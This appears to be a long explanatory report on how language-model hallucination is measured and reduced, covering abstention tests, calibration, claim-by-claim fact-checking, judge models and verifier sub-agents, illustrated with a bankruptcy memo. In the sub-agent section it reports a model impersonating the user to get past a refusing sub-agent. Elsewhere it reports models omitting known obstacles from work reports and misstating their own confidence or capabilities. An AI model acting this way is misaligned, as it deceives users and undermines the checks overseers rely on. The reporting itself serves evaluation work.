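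Any answer that treats the term as real counts as a hallucination, so nobody has to look up a correct answer. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only has to decide whether each response abstains. To check the judge, Jung and Gonen had four graduate students, one of them an author, label 120 responses. For each student, they compared how well the judge and the student agreed with the other three students. The judge passed all four comparisons, but the test allows for a judge being cheaper than a person, so it could pass while agreeing slightly less often than the student did. The result supports using the judge for this yes-or-no decision, but 120 responses are too few to show that it works equally well for every model and subject.

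Hallucination rates depended heavily on how the question was worded. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model tested, hallucinated on 6% of invented terms when asked whether the term existed, and on 42% when asked what it meant. Lawyers tend to ask what a case held, not whether it exists, so the higher figure is more relevant to their work. Specialised training did not reduce hallucination in SaulLM, a legal model with 7 billion parameters. It hallucinated on 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it was built from.

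Of the six models that took the whole test, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had the lowest overall rate, at 7%. It also abstained fairly often on common, real terms, so some of its low rate comes from a general reluctance to answer. Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses that abstained and found that 11 still made false claims about related subjects.

Results on invented terms seem to carry over to obscure real ones, which matters because few users ask about things that don't exist. Across models and question types, abstention on invented terms correlated strongly with abstention on rare real terms (0.78) and only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31). Jung and Gonen also noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstained correctly when the search found nothing. This may help less with rare terms, because searches for them return a few poor matches.

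### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage and selective risk, the two measures worked out earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, have simple formulas:

- Coverage = questions answered / all questions
- Selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Multiplying the share of questions a model attempts by the share of those attempts that are wrong gives wrong answers as a share of all questions. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why all three figures matter. It asked 25 models for short overviews of randomly chosen people, places and works, each including three specific facts. An automatic filter sorted the responses into abstentions, hallucinations, and those that matched the subject's Wikipedia description. The table counts hallucinations as wrong answers.

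| Model | Matched | Abstained | Hallucinated, of all questions | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 68.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 2.5% | 58.7% | 97.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 10.1% | 7.4% | 89.9% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.5% | 49.7% | 3.9% | 50.3% | 7.7% |

Llama and Gemma matched the description equally often, which Robertson and colleagues take as a sign of equally broad knowledge. Llama hallucinated about half as often as Gemma because it abstained on nearly a third of the questions. Their knowledge may not be exactly equal, since Llama could have known something about the subjects on which it abstained.

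GPT-5 mini hallucinated on about half as many questions as GPT-5, but it declined to answer half the test, and the answers it did give were hardly more reliable than GPT-5's. Someone who compared only hallucination rates would probably choose the wrong model. All these figures are approximate, because the filter agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time, and a response that matches the right subject can still get individual facts wrong.

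### Choosing a confidence threshold

If a model attaches a confidence score to each answer, its user can set a cut-off and discard answers that score below it. A later section covers where such scores come from. The table below lists ten hypothetical answers. Each row shows the coverage and selective risk if the user keeps that answer and all those above it.

| Confidence | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
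|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.92 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.85 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.70 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.55 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

For a user who can accept a selective risk of 15%, the lowest cut-off that meets the limit is 0.70, which keeps seven answers, one of them wrong. With a limit of 10%, the cut-off rises to 0.92, which keeps only three answers. Penalizing wrong answers gives a similar result. The best cut-off is 0.70 if a wrong answer loses twice as many points as a right one gains, and 0.92 if it loses nine times as many.

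Ten answers are far too few for a real decision. Even if three out of three answers are right, the true error rate could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, a tester would need about 59 correct answers in a row. Those answers should also be new, since a cut-off nearly always looks better on the data used to choose it.

Calibration error measures how far the confidence scores are from being well calibrated. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps according to group size:

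Calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the table, the four answers at 0.90 or above have an average confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.75, a gap of 0.19. The gap is 0.22 for the next three answers and 0.18 for the last three, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.19 + 0.3 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.18, or about 0.20. If the tester puts all ten answers in one group, the error falls to 0.07, because overconfidence at the top cancels underconfidence in the middle. Readers therefore learn little from a published calibration error unless they know how the answers were grouped.

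A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful confidence cut-off for declining. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.70 and got 70% of them right would have a calibration error of zero, but no cut-off could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Training models to abstain

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and the team varied the reward r for "I don't know". Answering pays when p − (1 − p) is greater than r, so the reward sets a confidence threshold of (1 + r)/2. At r = −0.5 the threshold is 25%, which a random guess among four options achieves, and both models stopped abstaining altogether. Higher rewards had these effects:

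| Model | Reward for "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3, 2 billion parameters | Before training | 6.6% | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| | 0 | 78% | 15% | 6% |
| | 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Before training | 7.3% | 65.4% | 27.3% |
| | 0 | 16% | 55.7% | 27% |
| | 0.3 | 41% | 48% | 10.3% |

With a reward of 0.3 for declining, Qwen3 gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also about 17 fewer right ones. Its selective risk, the share of attempted answers that were wrong, fell from 29% to 18%, which could justify the lost right answers where errors have serious consequences. At the same setting, Granite learned to decline every question. The test had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

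*AbstentionOPSD* (November 2026) had a much smaller side effect. The method trains a model to respond without instructions the way it already responds when told to abstain from unanswerable questions. The researchers trained on a single problem about the price of a payphone call, with the initial rate missing. After ten updates, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters handled 86% of unanswerable test questions correctly, up from 47%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it abstained on 3.2% of them, up from none. The version with 8 billion parameters changed by similar amounts. The gain disappeared when the researchers trained on the same problem with the rate restored, so the gain depended on the missing information.

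Giving the model the instruction without any training achieved much of the same gain. It raised the score on unanswerable questions from 47% to 75%, with almost no loss of right answers. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the instruction worked better than the training.

### Why a model answers anyway

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's working often explicitly identified something missing from the question, but in 43% of those cases the model still gave an unsupported answer. Training reduced that to 4.5% but hardly changed the internal signal that separates solvable from unsolvable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) had also found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but do not report the difference.

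Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that control whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first word, it computes a score for every word it might write. The team took the highest score among words that begin an abstention and subtracted it from the highest score among all other words. A positive result means the model leans towards answering, and the sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. On unanswerable questions, the result was positive 27% of the time.

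The researchers then learned which of the model's components they could turn down or off without losing its distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. Typically, about 5% of the components mattered. Those that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to overcome the tendency to answer. Strengthening the components that favour answering almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions even when the components that favour abstaining were strengthened a thousandfold. This is good evidence that the components affect the decision, though it doesn't explain why training produced them.

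A small classifier that reads these components made the right decision 12 points more often than the models themselves, and it cut abstentions on answerable questions from 32% to 13%. The approach also raised accuracy on new datasets by about 6 points for two larger models, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters. It addresses only unanswerable questions, so it would not catch a confident mistake about a question that has an answer.

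None of these training and circuit studies included a frontier model. *AbstentionOPSD* lists larger models with other designs as untested. Both methods also need access to a model's internals, which customers of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google don't have. Those customers can still tell the model when to abstain and measure the effect on paired questions from their own work.

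## Checking long answers claim by claim

A legal memo can contain a hundred statements, most of them right, so marking the whole memo correct or incorrect says little about its accuracy. Testers instead divide long answers into separate claims and check each one.

### The procedure

1. **Split the text into claims.** Each claim should state one thing and make sense on its own, so "it ended on June 8" becomes "the deadline for objecting to the discharge ended on June 8".
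2. **Set aside what nobody can check.** A grader can check whether the creditor filed on June 15, but not whether the debtor "has an attractive case".
3. **Find evidence.** Depending on the test, this means the documents that the model received, an encyclopedia, a web search or an expert's own knowledge.
4. **Label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.** In the bankruptcy example from the first section, the court's notice contradicts the claim that the creditors' meeting was set for March 5. If the memo also claimed that the creditor's lawyer had phoned the clerk, and nothing in the file mentioned a call, that claim would be unsupported.
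5. **Aggregate the labels.** The usual result is the share of claims with a given label, but a tester can also report the share of documents with at least one bad claim.

How a grader splits a text into claims can greatly change its score. For example, everything in this sentence is correct except the holding: "In *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the deadline for objecting to a debtor's discharge is jurisdictional."

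| Claims after splitting | Supported |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence as one claim | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| The case dates from 2004; the Court held that the deadline is jurisdictional | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| *Kontrick* is a real case; it dates from 2004; the Supreme Court decided it; it concerned the deadline for objecting to a discharge; the Court held that the deadline is jurisdictional | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The sentence is equally misleading in all three rows. Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can also count one error several times. If a sentence about the invented *Ostrander-Pell* case gives its court, year, facts and outcome, one fabrication counts as four or five false claims.

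The later steps also affect the score. If a memo has 100 checkable claims, of which 90 are supported, 2 contradicted and 8 unsupported, its error rate is 2% or 10% depending on whether unsupported claims count as errors. Two claim-level rates are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same splitter, evidence and labels.

### Origins in FActScore and SAFE

The method became popular with *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked models for biographies, split these into short "atomic facts", and had people check each fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58% of ChatGPT's facts. An automated version came within about two points of the human scores. FActScore measures only precision, the share of stated facts that are supported, so a biography consisting of one true fact would score 100%.

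Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, replaced Wikipedia with Google. In their system, SAFE, a language model splits the answer, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, drops irrelevant claims, and runs several searches on each of the rest before it decides whether the results support the claim. They also added a reward for completeness. If S is the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of supported claims a reader would want, then:

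- Precision = S / (S + N)
- Recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K set at 64, an answer with five supported claims and no unsupported ones has a precision of 100% but an F1@K of only 14%. An answer with 60 supported and 6 unsupported claims scores 92%. The second answer is more informative, but its six unsupported claims could embarrass anyone who relies on them, and K does not reflect which facts the reader needed.

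Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are long out of date, but test designers still have to decide how to treat length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the opposite problem in HealthBench, which grades health answers against a rubric. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts points for length. On the version for clinicians, the deduction is 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

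### Tests from 2025 and 2026

FACTS Grounding, from Google, tests whether a model's responses keep to a document supplied with each request. The documents run up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words, and come from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Judge models check whether the response deals with the request and whether the document supports everything in it. A response must pass both checks, so a model cannot score well by replying with one safe sentence that doesn't deal with the request. Google released a second version in December 2025 as part of a suite that also tests closed-book knowledge, search and questions about images.

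Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, asks models to summarise articles using only what each article contains. A classifier called HHEM, which is much smaller than the models it grades, scores how consistent each summary is with its source. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below a cut-off. The best models had reached rates below 1% on a set of about 1,000 short news items. In November 2025 Vectara replaced that set with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as the FACTS documents. Several leading models had rates above 10% on the new set.

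Open-ended answers are harder to grade because the evidence could be anywhere. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) avoided searching for evidence by asking models for a biography of Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, and checking the results from personal knowledge. The errors included wrong universities, invented awards and a doctorate dated 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008. Of the 33 models ranked, 13 made no false statements.

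| Test | Material | Judge | Denominator | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, version 2 | Requests about a supplied document | Models from more than one developer | All responses | Fully supported: Gemini 2.5 Pro 74%, Gemini 3 Pro 69% (December 2025) |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summaries of supplied articles | HHEM classifier | Summaries the model produced | Inconsistent: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 13.6% (November 2025); DeepSeek V4 Pro 8.6% (2026) |
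| MonperrusBench | One biography per model, no documents | The subject of the biography | None (a count of false facts) | Claude Opus 4.5: 0; Kimi K2: 8 (February 2026) |

The DeepSeek figure comes from the website CodingFleet. CodingFleet also reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model had a hallucination rate of 4.1% on Vectara's test through one hosting company and 4.9% through another. Hosts can compress a model or change its settings, so a buyer should test the service that staff will use.

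None of the three benchmarks divides errors by the number of claims. FACTS and Vectara fail a whole response for one bad statement, and MonperrusBench counts errors without adjusting for length. The longest biography, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, and had at least ten errors, while the shortest had none. Without the number of claims in each, a reader can't tell how much of the difference in errors is due to length.

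### Why rankings disagree

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score when Google released the FACTS suite, largely because it did well on closed-book questions (76%, against 63% for Gemini 2.5 Pro) and on search. But it was worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at keeping its answers to what a supplied document said, and its hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard was about four times that of Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model.

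One likely reason is that knowledge helps a model answer closed-book questions but can make its summaries less faithful. When summarizing a court notice, a model that knows bankruptcy law might add that a judge may extend the deadline for cause. The addition is true and perhaps useful, but if the notice doesn't mention extensions, a faithfulness test counts it against the model. A model that knows less, or copies more, has fewer opportunities to make this mistake.

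Length also affects the score when one unsupported sentence fails the whole summary. If 1% of a model's sentences are unsupported and the errors are independent, about 5% of its five-sentence summaries will fail, and about 14% of its fifteen-sentence ones. Two models with the same rate of unsupported sentences can therefore have failure rates that differ nearly threefold because of summary length alone.

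The tests also treat refusals differently. Vectara's test reports refusals in a separate answer rate, so a model that declines to summarise a difficult article avoids a possible failure. On FACTS Grounding, a response that doesn't address the request lowers the score. For someone choosing a tool to summarise contracts, the faithfulness results are more relevant than a closed-book ranking if the answer rate is close to 100%.

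### Error rates in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has published error rates both per claim and per response. In its tests of the GPT-5 series, a grading model with web access checked answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine, a news site, relays these results from the system card for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
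|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The rates per response are six to seven times as high as the rates per claim, although both describe the same answers. The rate per response is more useful to someone who will rely on a whole answer. Neither rate applies directly to a long memo. If 0.8% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, 55% of memos with 100 claims would contain at least one error. Errors tend to cluster, because one misunderstanding leads to several false statements, so the real share would probably be lower. But legal questions may be harder than the average ChatGPT prompt, which would raise the share.

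Reports often confuse the number of factual errors with the number of responses that contain at least one. van Weelie (2026) writes at the start of *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* that the updated Sol makes "about 68% fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.5 Instant, but further down reports OpenAI's finding that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common. The number of errors could have fallen by more or less than that, depending on how many errors each faulty response contained.

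The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card gives no error rate per claim. OpenAI took conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors and measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. They therefore can't be compared with GPT-5.2's 5.8%, even though both are rates per response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update, lists this as its only hallucination test.

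The best-known figure for Astra comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, which gives results on an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. This benchmark probably measures misleading claims a model makes about its own capabilities, which might include claiming access to a tool it lacks, rather than errors about the world. The announcement's table lists it under alignment, and the text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" with a threefold improvement in such claims, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. If that reading is right, the 4.2% is no evidence about how often Astra misstates a court's holding.

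The figure was also unstable. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate was 4.2% in the first copies on September 3, 2% that evening, and 4.2% again by the following night. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. For part of a day, Sol's rate was therefore nearly five times Astra's, up from about three times. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Noise of that size would be as large as Astra's whole rate.

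Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card does not give the number of test items. That number matters for a rate this low. On 500 items, 4.2% would be 21 failures, and the true rate could be from about 3% to 6%.

### How judge models err

A judge can go wrong at any step of the procedure. When it splits a text into claims, it may lose context and check "the deadline" in one claim against evidence about a different deadline. If its search misses the right document, it may mark a true claim as unsupported. The search may also return a web page with the same mistake as the answer, or the judge may accept a claim because it resembles something in its training data. Judges can also favor their own responses. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, models rated their own responses about 3% higher than other models' responses on average, which is why Google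 averages over several judges.

Testers validate these judges against human labels, as the PhantomBench study did. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they decided that SAFE had been right in 76. OpenAI's card for the original GPT-5 reports that its grader agreed with people on 75% of claims, and that a manual review of the disagreements suggested the grader caught more errors than the people did. Both reviews call for some caution because the judge's own developers carried them out. But human labels clearly contain errors too, and those errors affect any measurement of a judge against them.

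Agreement with human labels is a poor measure of a judge when false claims are rare. If 3% of claims are false, a judge that approves every claim agrees with perfect human labels 97% of the time. Two other measures avoid this problem: sensitivity, the share of false claims that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of true claims that it approves. The judge that approves every claim has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%.

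Monperrus tested five judges on the biographies and reported their sensitivity (also called recall) and their precision, the share of flagged claims that were errors. Gemini 3 Pro Preview found 88% of the errors, and 99% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o mini found 34%, and only 25% of its flags were correct. Skill at judging had little to do with accuracy in writing, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview's own biography contained four false facts and GPT-4o mini's contained none. The task was much easier than normal fact-checking because each judge received a list of all the false facts Monperrus had found and only had to identify which ones appeared in the text. A judge that had to find the errors itself would probably do worse.

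### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true rate from the flagged rate. The flagged claims consist of the false claims that the judge catches and the good claims that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

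Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect screening test. If a judge with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.97 flags 5% of sentences, the true rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%.

In a sample of 1,000 sentences, that means about 26 are false. The judge flags 21 of them and misses 5. It also flags 29 of the 974 good sentences, for a total of 50 flags. More than half of the flags are therefore false alarms, even though the judge correctly passes 97% of the good sentences. A lawyer who reviews the flagged sentences will clear most of them, and the five missed errors will still be in the text.

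The estimate depends heavily on specificity. With 5% of sentences flagged and a sensitivity of 0.80, it changes as follows:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.1% |
| 0.98 | 3.8% |
| 0.97 | 2.6% |
| 0.96 | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 0% |

Testers therefore need a large sample of human-labelled good sentences. If the judge wrongly flags 9 out of 300, its measured specificity is 0.97, but the real value could be from about 0.94 to 0.98. The true error rate could then be from zero to about 4%. If the formula gives a negative number, either chance is responsible or the judge's specificity is higher on this material than on the validation sample.

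The correction can also change a comparison between models. If the same judge flags 5% of one model's sentences and 4% of another's, the second model seems to make a fifth fewer errors. The corrected rates are 2.6% and 1.3%, so the second model makes about half as many. This assumes the judge is equally good at grading both models, which may be false if one of them comes from the same developer as the judge or makes subtler mistakes.

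False alarms add up across a document. If a judge has a specificity of 0.97 and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in about 60% of error-free documents that are 30 sentences long. A test that fails a whole document for one flagged sentence therefore needs a judge with far higher specificity than a test that reports a rate per sentence.

### What a rate per claim leaves out

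Even with a perfect judge, the rate doesn't count omissions, so the bankruptcy memo could score 100% while leaving out the binding decision on misleading notices. F1@K also scores an answer against an expected number of facts, but this hardly helps, because a memo can reach that number with facts that don't matter.

Models can also leave out problems they met while doing the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the successors to GPT-6 Astra were more likely than Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. For example, an agent might truthfully report that it checked nineteen citations and found them accurate, without mentioning that it could not open the twentieth.

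The rate also gives every claim the same weight, so it does not distinguish material hallucinations, which would mislead a reader on a point of substance, from minor ones. OpenAI's count of major errors partly addresses this, but no claim-level measure addresses emphasis. A memo might spend four pages on how to count the sixty days and mention the misleading notice in half a sentence near the end. Even if all its claims were accurate, a busy partner would probably come away with the wrong view of the case.

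Splitting a text into claims also removes the reasoning that connects them. A memo for the creditor might argue, "The creditor filed a week late. The deadline is not jurisdictional. The complaint can therefore go ahead." The first two sentences are true, but the third does not follow from them, because a deadline that is not jurisdictional still binds the creditor if the debtor objects in time. The conclusion may still be right, since the court's misleading notice could excuse the delay. A grader that checked the three claims separately might therefore label all of them supported, but a lawyer who relied on this argument in court would probably lose.

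To catch such faults, a grader has to read the whole document and know what a good one would contain. Benchmarks for complete legal drafts, which a later section covers, therefore give their judges a rubric written by lawyers.

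## Self-checking and verification by sub-agents

A model can check its own draft for errors before anyone reads it, or a second model or an ordinary program can do so. These checks differ mainly in how independent they are of the model that wrote the draft. A checker that relies on that model's knowledge will probably miss errors in that knowledge, while one that consults a case-law database may catch them. The table lists seven checks, from least to most independent, and applies them to the bankruptcy paragraph from the first section.

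| Check | Can catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for confidence | Guesses the model can recognise as guesses, perhaps *Ostrander-Pell* | Confident mistakes, such as the holding of *Kontrick* |
| Comparing several answers | Details that change from run to run, such as an invented case name | A date the model misreads the same way every time |
| Writing and answering check questions | Claims the model would get right if asked directly | Rules the model has learned wrongly |
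| Reading internal activity | False claims that leave a trace of doubt inside the model | False claims that look true inside the model |
| Sub-agent with a fresh context | The misread date, if the checker receives the notice | The false rule on extensions, if the checker has learned it too |
| Sub-agent with search | The holding of *Kontrick*, the false rule and perhaps the missing decision | Anything the search does not return |
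| Program that looks up citations | *Ostrander-Pell* | Everything else in the paragraph |

### Checks that use only the model

The check that takes the least compute is to ask the model how sure it is. In Şenol's method from the first section, the model scores its confidence in each fact it needs and answers only if the average reaches a cut-off. Şenol tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. With the cut-off at 0.90, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of questions, but right answers also fell, from 86.9% to about 79%. The method therefore lost about two right answers for every wrong one it prevented, and it needed three model calls per question instead of one. Lowering the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.50 changed little, which suggests that the models rarely gave middling scores.

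The method depends on the model reporting when it is unsure. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

Sampling doesn't rely on the model's own account of its confidence. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, asks a model the same question several times and compares each sentence of one answer with the other answers. Invented details tend to vary, while well-learned facts tend to recur. The difficulty is that two answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning:

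1. Ask the model the same question several times, with settings that let its answers vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge.
3. Find the share p of answers in each group. A more precise version uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p, and treat answers above a chosen cut-off as unreliable.

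If a model gives the filing deadline as June 8 in all ten answers, however it formats the date, the entropy is 0. If seven answers give June 8 and three give May 4, the entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or 0.61. Ten different dates give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues split a long text into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and measure how much the model's new answers vary.

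The models in those tests are obsolete, but sampling still can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If a model misreads the bankruptcy notice the same way in all ten runs, the entropy is zero. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a similar check on ten questions whose sources contradicted each other. The check combined agreement between three answers with two related signals. It let GPT-4o answer seven of the ten questions when it should have abstained, because GPT-4o had picked one source and kept to it. Simply telling the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented all seven errors, but also made it abstain on one of ten answerable questions. GPT-4o is old and the test was tiny, but a newer model that consistently trusted one source would also pass the check.

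Chain-of-Verification, which researchers at Meta described in 2023, has a model write questions about its own draft, answer them and then revise. In their example, a model asked for politicians born in New York lists Hillary Clinton, but correctly answers "Chicago" when asked where she was born. The method works best when the model answers without seeing its draft, because otherwise it tends to repeat what it wrote. It can recover only knowledge that the model already has but failed to use.

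Current agents already check their own work without much prompting. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks. After reaching a complete solution, the agents tried to verify it 99.5% of the time. Many wrong solutions still passed their checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Telling an agent to check its work is therefore unlikely to help much.

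A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of open-weight models judge the same claims. Going by their written verdicts, both models accepted 13.3% of the false claims. With probes, that fell to 9.1%. The probes did better because each was more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as the written verdicts' errors (0.28 against 0.25). Customers of commercial models can't run probes.

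### How a checking sub-agent works

A sub-agent starts with an empty context and sees only what the system gives it. For a legal memo, a sensible workflow would be:

1. The system gives the checker the memo, the client's question and the original documents, including the court's notice. It leaves out the author's reasoning.
2. The checker examines one claim or citation at a time. It also runs a separate search for contrary authority.
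3. For each claim, it returns a verdict of supported, contradicted or not verified, with the passage it relied on.
4. The author or a separate editing agent corrects clear mistakes, and a lawyer decides disputes about the law.

It is debatable whether the checker should see the author's conclusion. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) notes that an earlier answer can focus a check but can also anchor the checker, so that it drifts towards that answer. A checker has to see a citation to verify it, but for a calculation such as the filing deadline, it can work out the date from the notice before seeing the author's answer.

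A checker needs the third verdict, "not verified", because a failed search does not prove a claim false. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which agents gather evidence before they judge. In one test, a reviewing agent sent a rejection back because missing evidence "does not entail refutation". Likewise, a checker that can't find a recent bankruptcy decision may only have searched an incomplete database.

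*VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that produces several drafts, then uses one context to resolve the claims on which they differ and another to challenge the claims they share. The second context guards against treating agreement as proof.

Corrections can introduce new errors, so *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) restricts them. Its correcting model receives the draft and a list of up to ten violations, and is told to make only minimal local edits. The model runs only if the checks find at least two violations, so that one false alarm can't trigger a correction. That threshold would be unsuitable for legal citations, because even one invented case can embarrass a lawyer.

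The main agent should not write the checker's instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a sub-agent that refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new sub-agent with instructions that impersonated the user and falsely said that the user had written the review. A security check blocked the attempt. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but fixed instructions would remove the main agent's opportunity to mislead a checker this way.

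Anthropic also used a checker on the system card itself. It gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section, access to internal discussions and the ability to direct sub-agents. Anthropic told it to look for material misrepresentations and missing concerns, and to avoid reading earlier reviews. The figures that Mythos 5 spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its main reservations were about omissions, including two observations by outside testers that the draft mentioned only in aggregate. Anthropic's staff considered these points and explained that they needed third parties' approval to describe the two observations. A checker can evidently find omissions if it has the underlying records and is told to look for them, but one review doesn't show how many it misses.

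### What independence adds

A fresh context adds no new information if the checker is the same model with the same documents. *VeriHarness* suggests it might still help because the checker can concentrate on one claim, compare competing drafts, run a targeted search and follow a checklist built from past failures. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calls the advantage of a fresh context over self-checking "plausible and not established". To settle the question, a tester would have to give the same checking instructions to the model instance that wrote the drafts and to a fresh copy, then compare their results on those drafts.

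Search adds information only if the checker uses a source independent of the draft. In a database-recovery task in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, two different models approved a faulty solution after checking the recovered contents against the database that the agent itself had repaired. A legal checker would make the same mistake if it compared the dates in a memo with the memo author's summary of a notice instead of the notice itself.

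A program that looks up citations is the most independent of the seven checks because it contains no language model. It searches a case-law database for each case name and number and rejects the draft if any has no match. *VReAct* (2026), which describes programs of this type, argues that their verdicts should be binding, but warns that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness". The program would catch *Ostrander-Pell* every time, but it would always pass the *Kontrick* citation because that case exists. A more thorough version could check quotations word for word, but would still accept an accurate quotation that doesn't support the memo's argument.

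### Measuring whether a checker helps

Adding a verifier gives a system a second attempt at the task, which might improve the result even without an instruction to check. *When Tools Silently Lie* separates the effect of checking from that of a second attempt by comparing three setups. The first runs an agent once. The second runs it twice on the same task, without showing the first answer to the second run, and keeps the second answer. The third gives the first answer to the second run as an untrusted claim and asks for a check. Because the second and third setups both use two runs, comparing them is a fairer measure of what checking adds than comparing either with a single run.

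False alarms can be as serious as missed errors. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes a separate checking program for each task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, these checkers accepted only 45% of solutions known to be correct. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, both models rejected a sound video-processing program because it used a standard Python component and the task had listed only three other libraries. An equally literal legal checker might reject a memo's accurate paraphrase of a court opinion because the opinion uses different words.

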